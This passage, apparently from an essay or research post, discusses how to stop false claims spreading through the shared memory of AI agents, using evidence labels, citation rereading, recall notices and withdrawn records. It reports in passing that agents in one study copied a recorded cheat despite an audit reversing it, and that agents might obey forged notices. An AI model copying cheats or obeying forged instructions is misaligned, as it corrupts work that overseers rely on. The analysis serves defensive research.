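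Evidence codes would be simple to adopt. An agent could mark each claim as observed, reported by a colleague or inferred. In AI Village, the Heifer "validation" would have been marked as a colleague's report, beside a rejection that the agent had received itself. But labels help only if agents act on them, and source labels helped little in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* or in Yu and colleagues' groups. A firm rule, such as never copying a second-hand claim, might help more. It would limit chains of copying to a single step, as in the Gene Ontology's family trees, but nobody seems to have tested it on agents.

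GitHub's memory system comes closest to such a rule, because an agent is supposed to reread the code a memory cites before using the memory. A correction to the code therefore reaches every memory that cites it, without anyone having to find the copies. GitHub tested the system with planted memories but didn't measure whether other records based on a false memory were also repaired. The method also needs a source that an agent can open in seconds.

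Where no such source exists, the system has to notify the agents that hold a copy. The best evidence that this could work comes from Yu and colleagues' experiments, in which a direct notice cut acceptance of a false claim by two thirds. Agents might also obey a forged notice, so a real one would need a record of its own origin. The usage history in Tencent's Team Memory would at least show which agents to notify.

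A recall also has to cover the trajectories that a wrong rule has shaped. It can't retract emails that agents have already sent or correct models that have already trained on the claim.

Deleting a wrong record would also delete the information needed to trace its copies. One alternative, modeled on how the Gene Ontology handles obsolete terms, is to keep the record, mark it as withdrawn, state the reason, and leave it out of ordinary searches. An auditor could still use it to find the copies, and an agent that proposed the same claim again would see why it was withdrawn.

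Leaving withdrawn records out of ordinary searches is especially important when they contain bad conduct, because most of Vaid's agents copied a cheat even when the record beside it showed that an audit had reversed the decision to accept it.

It is hard to tell how much any of these records help people check agents' work. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) includes an experiment in which machine-learning researchers look for planted errors in a paper that agents wrote. One group gets the code and is not allowed to use AI. The other group also gets saved records of the agents' work and AI auditors that can answer questions about them. If the second group finds more errors, either the records or the auditors could be responsible. Separating their effects would require a third group that gets the code and the records but not the auditors.
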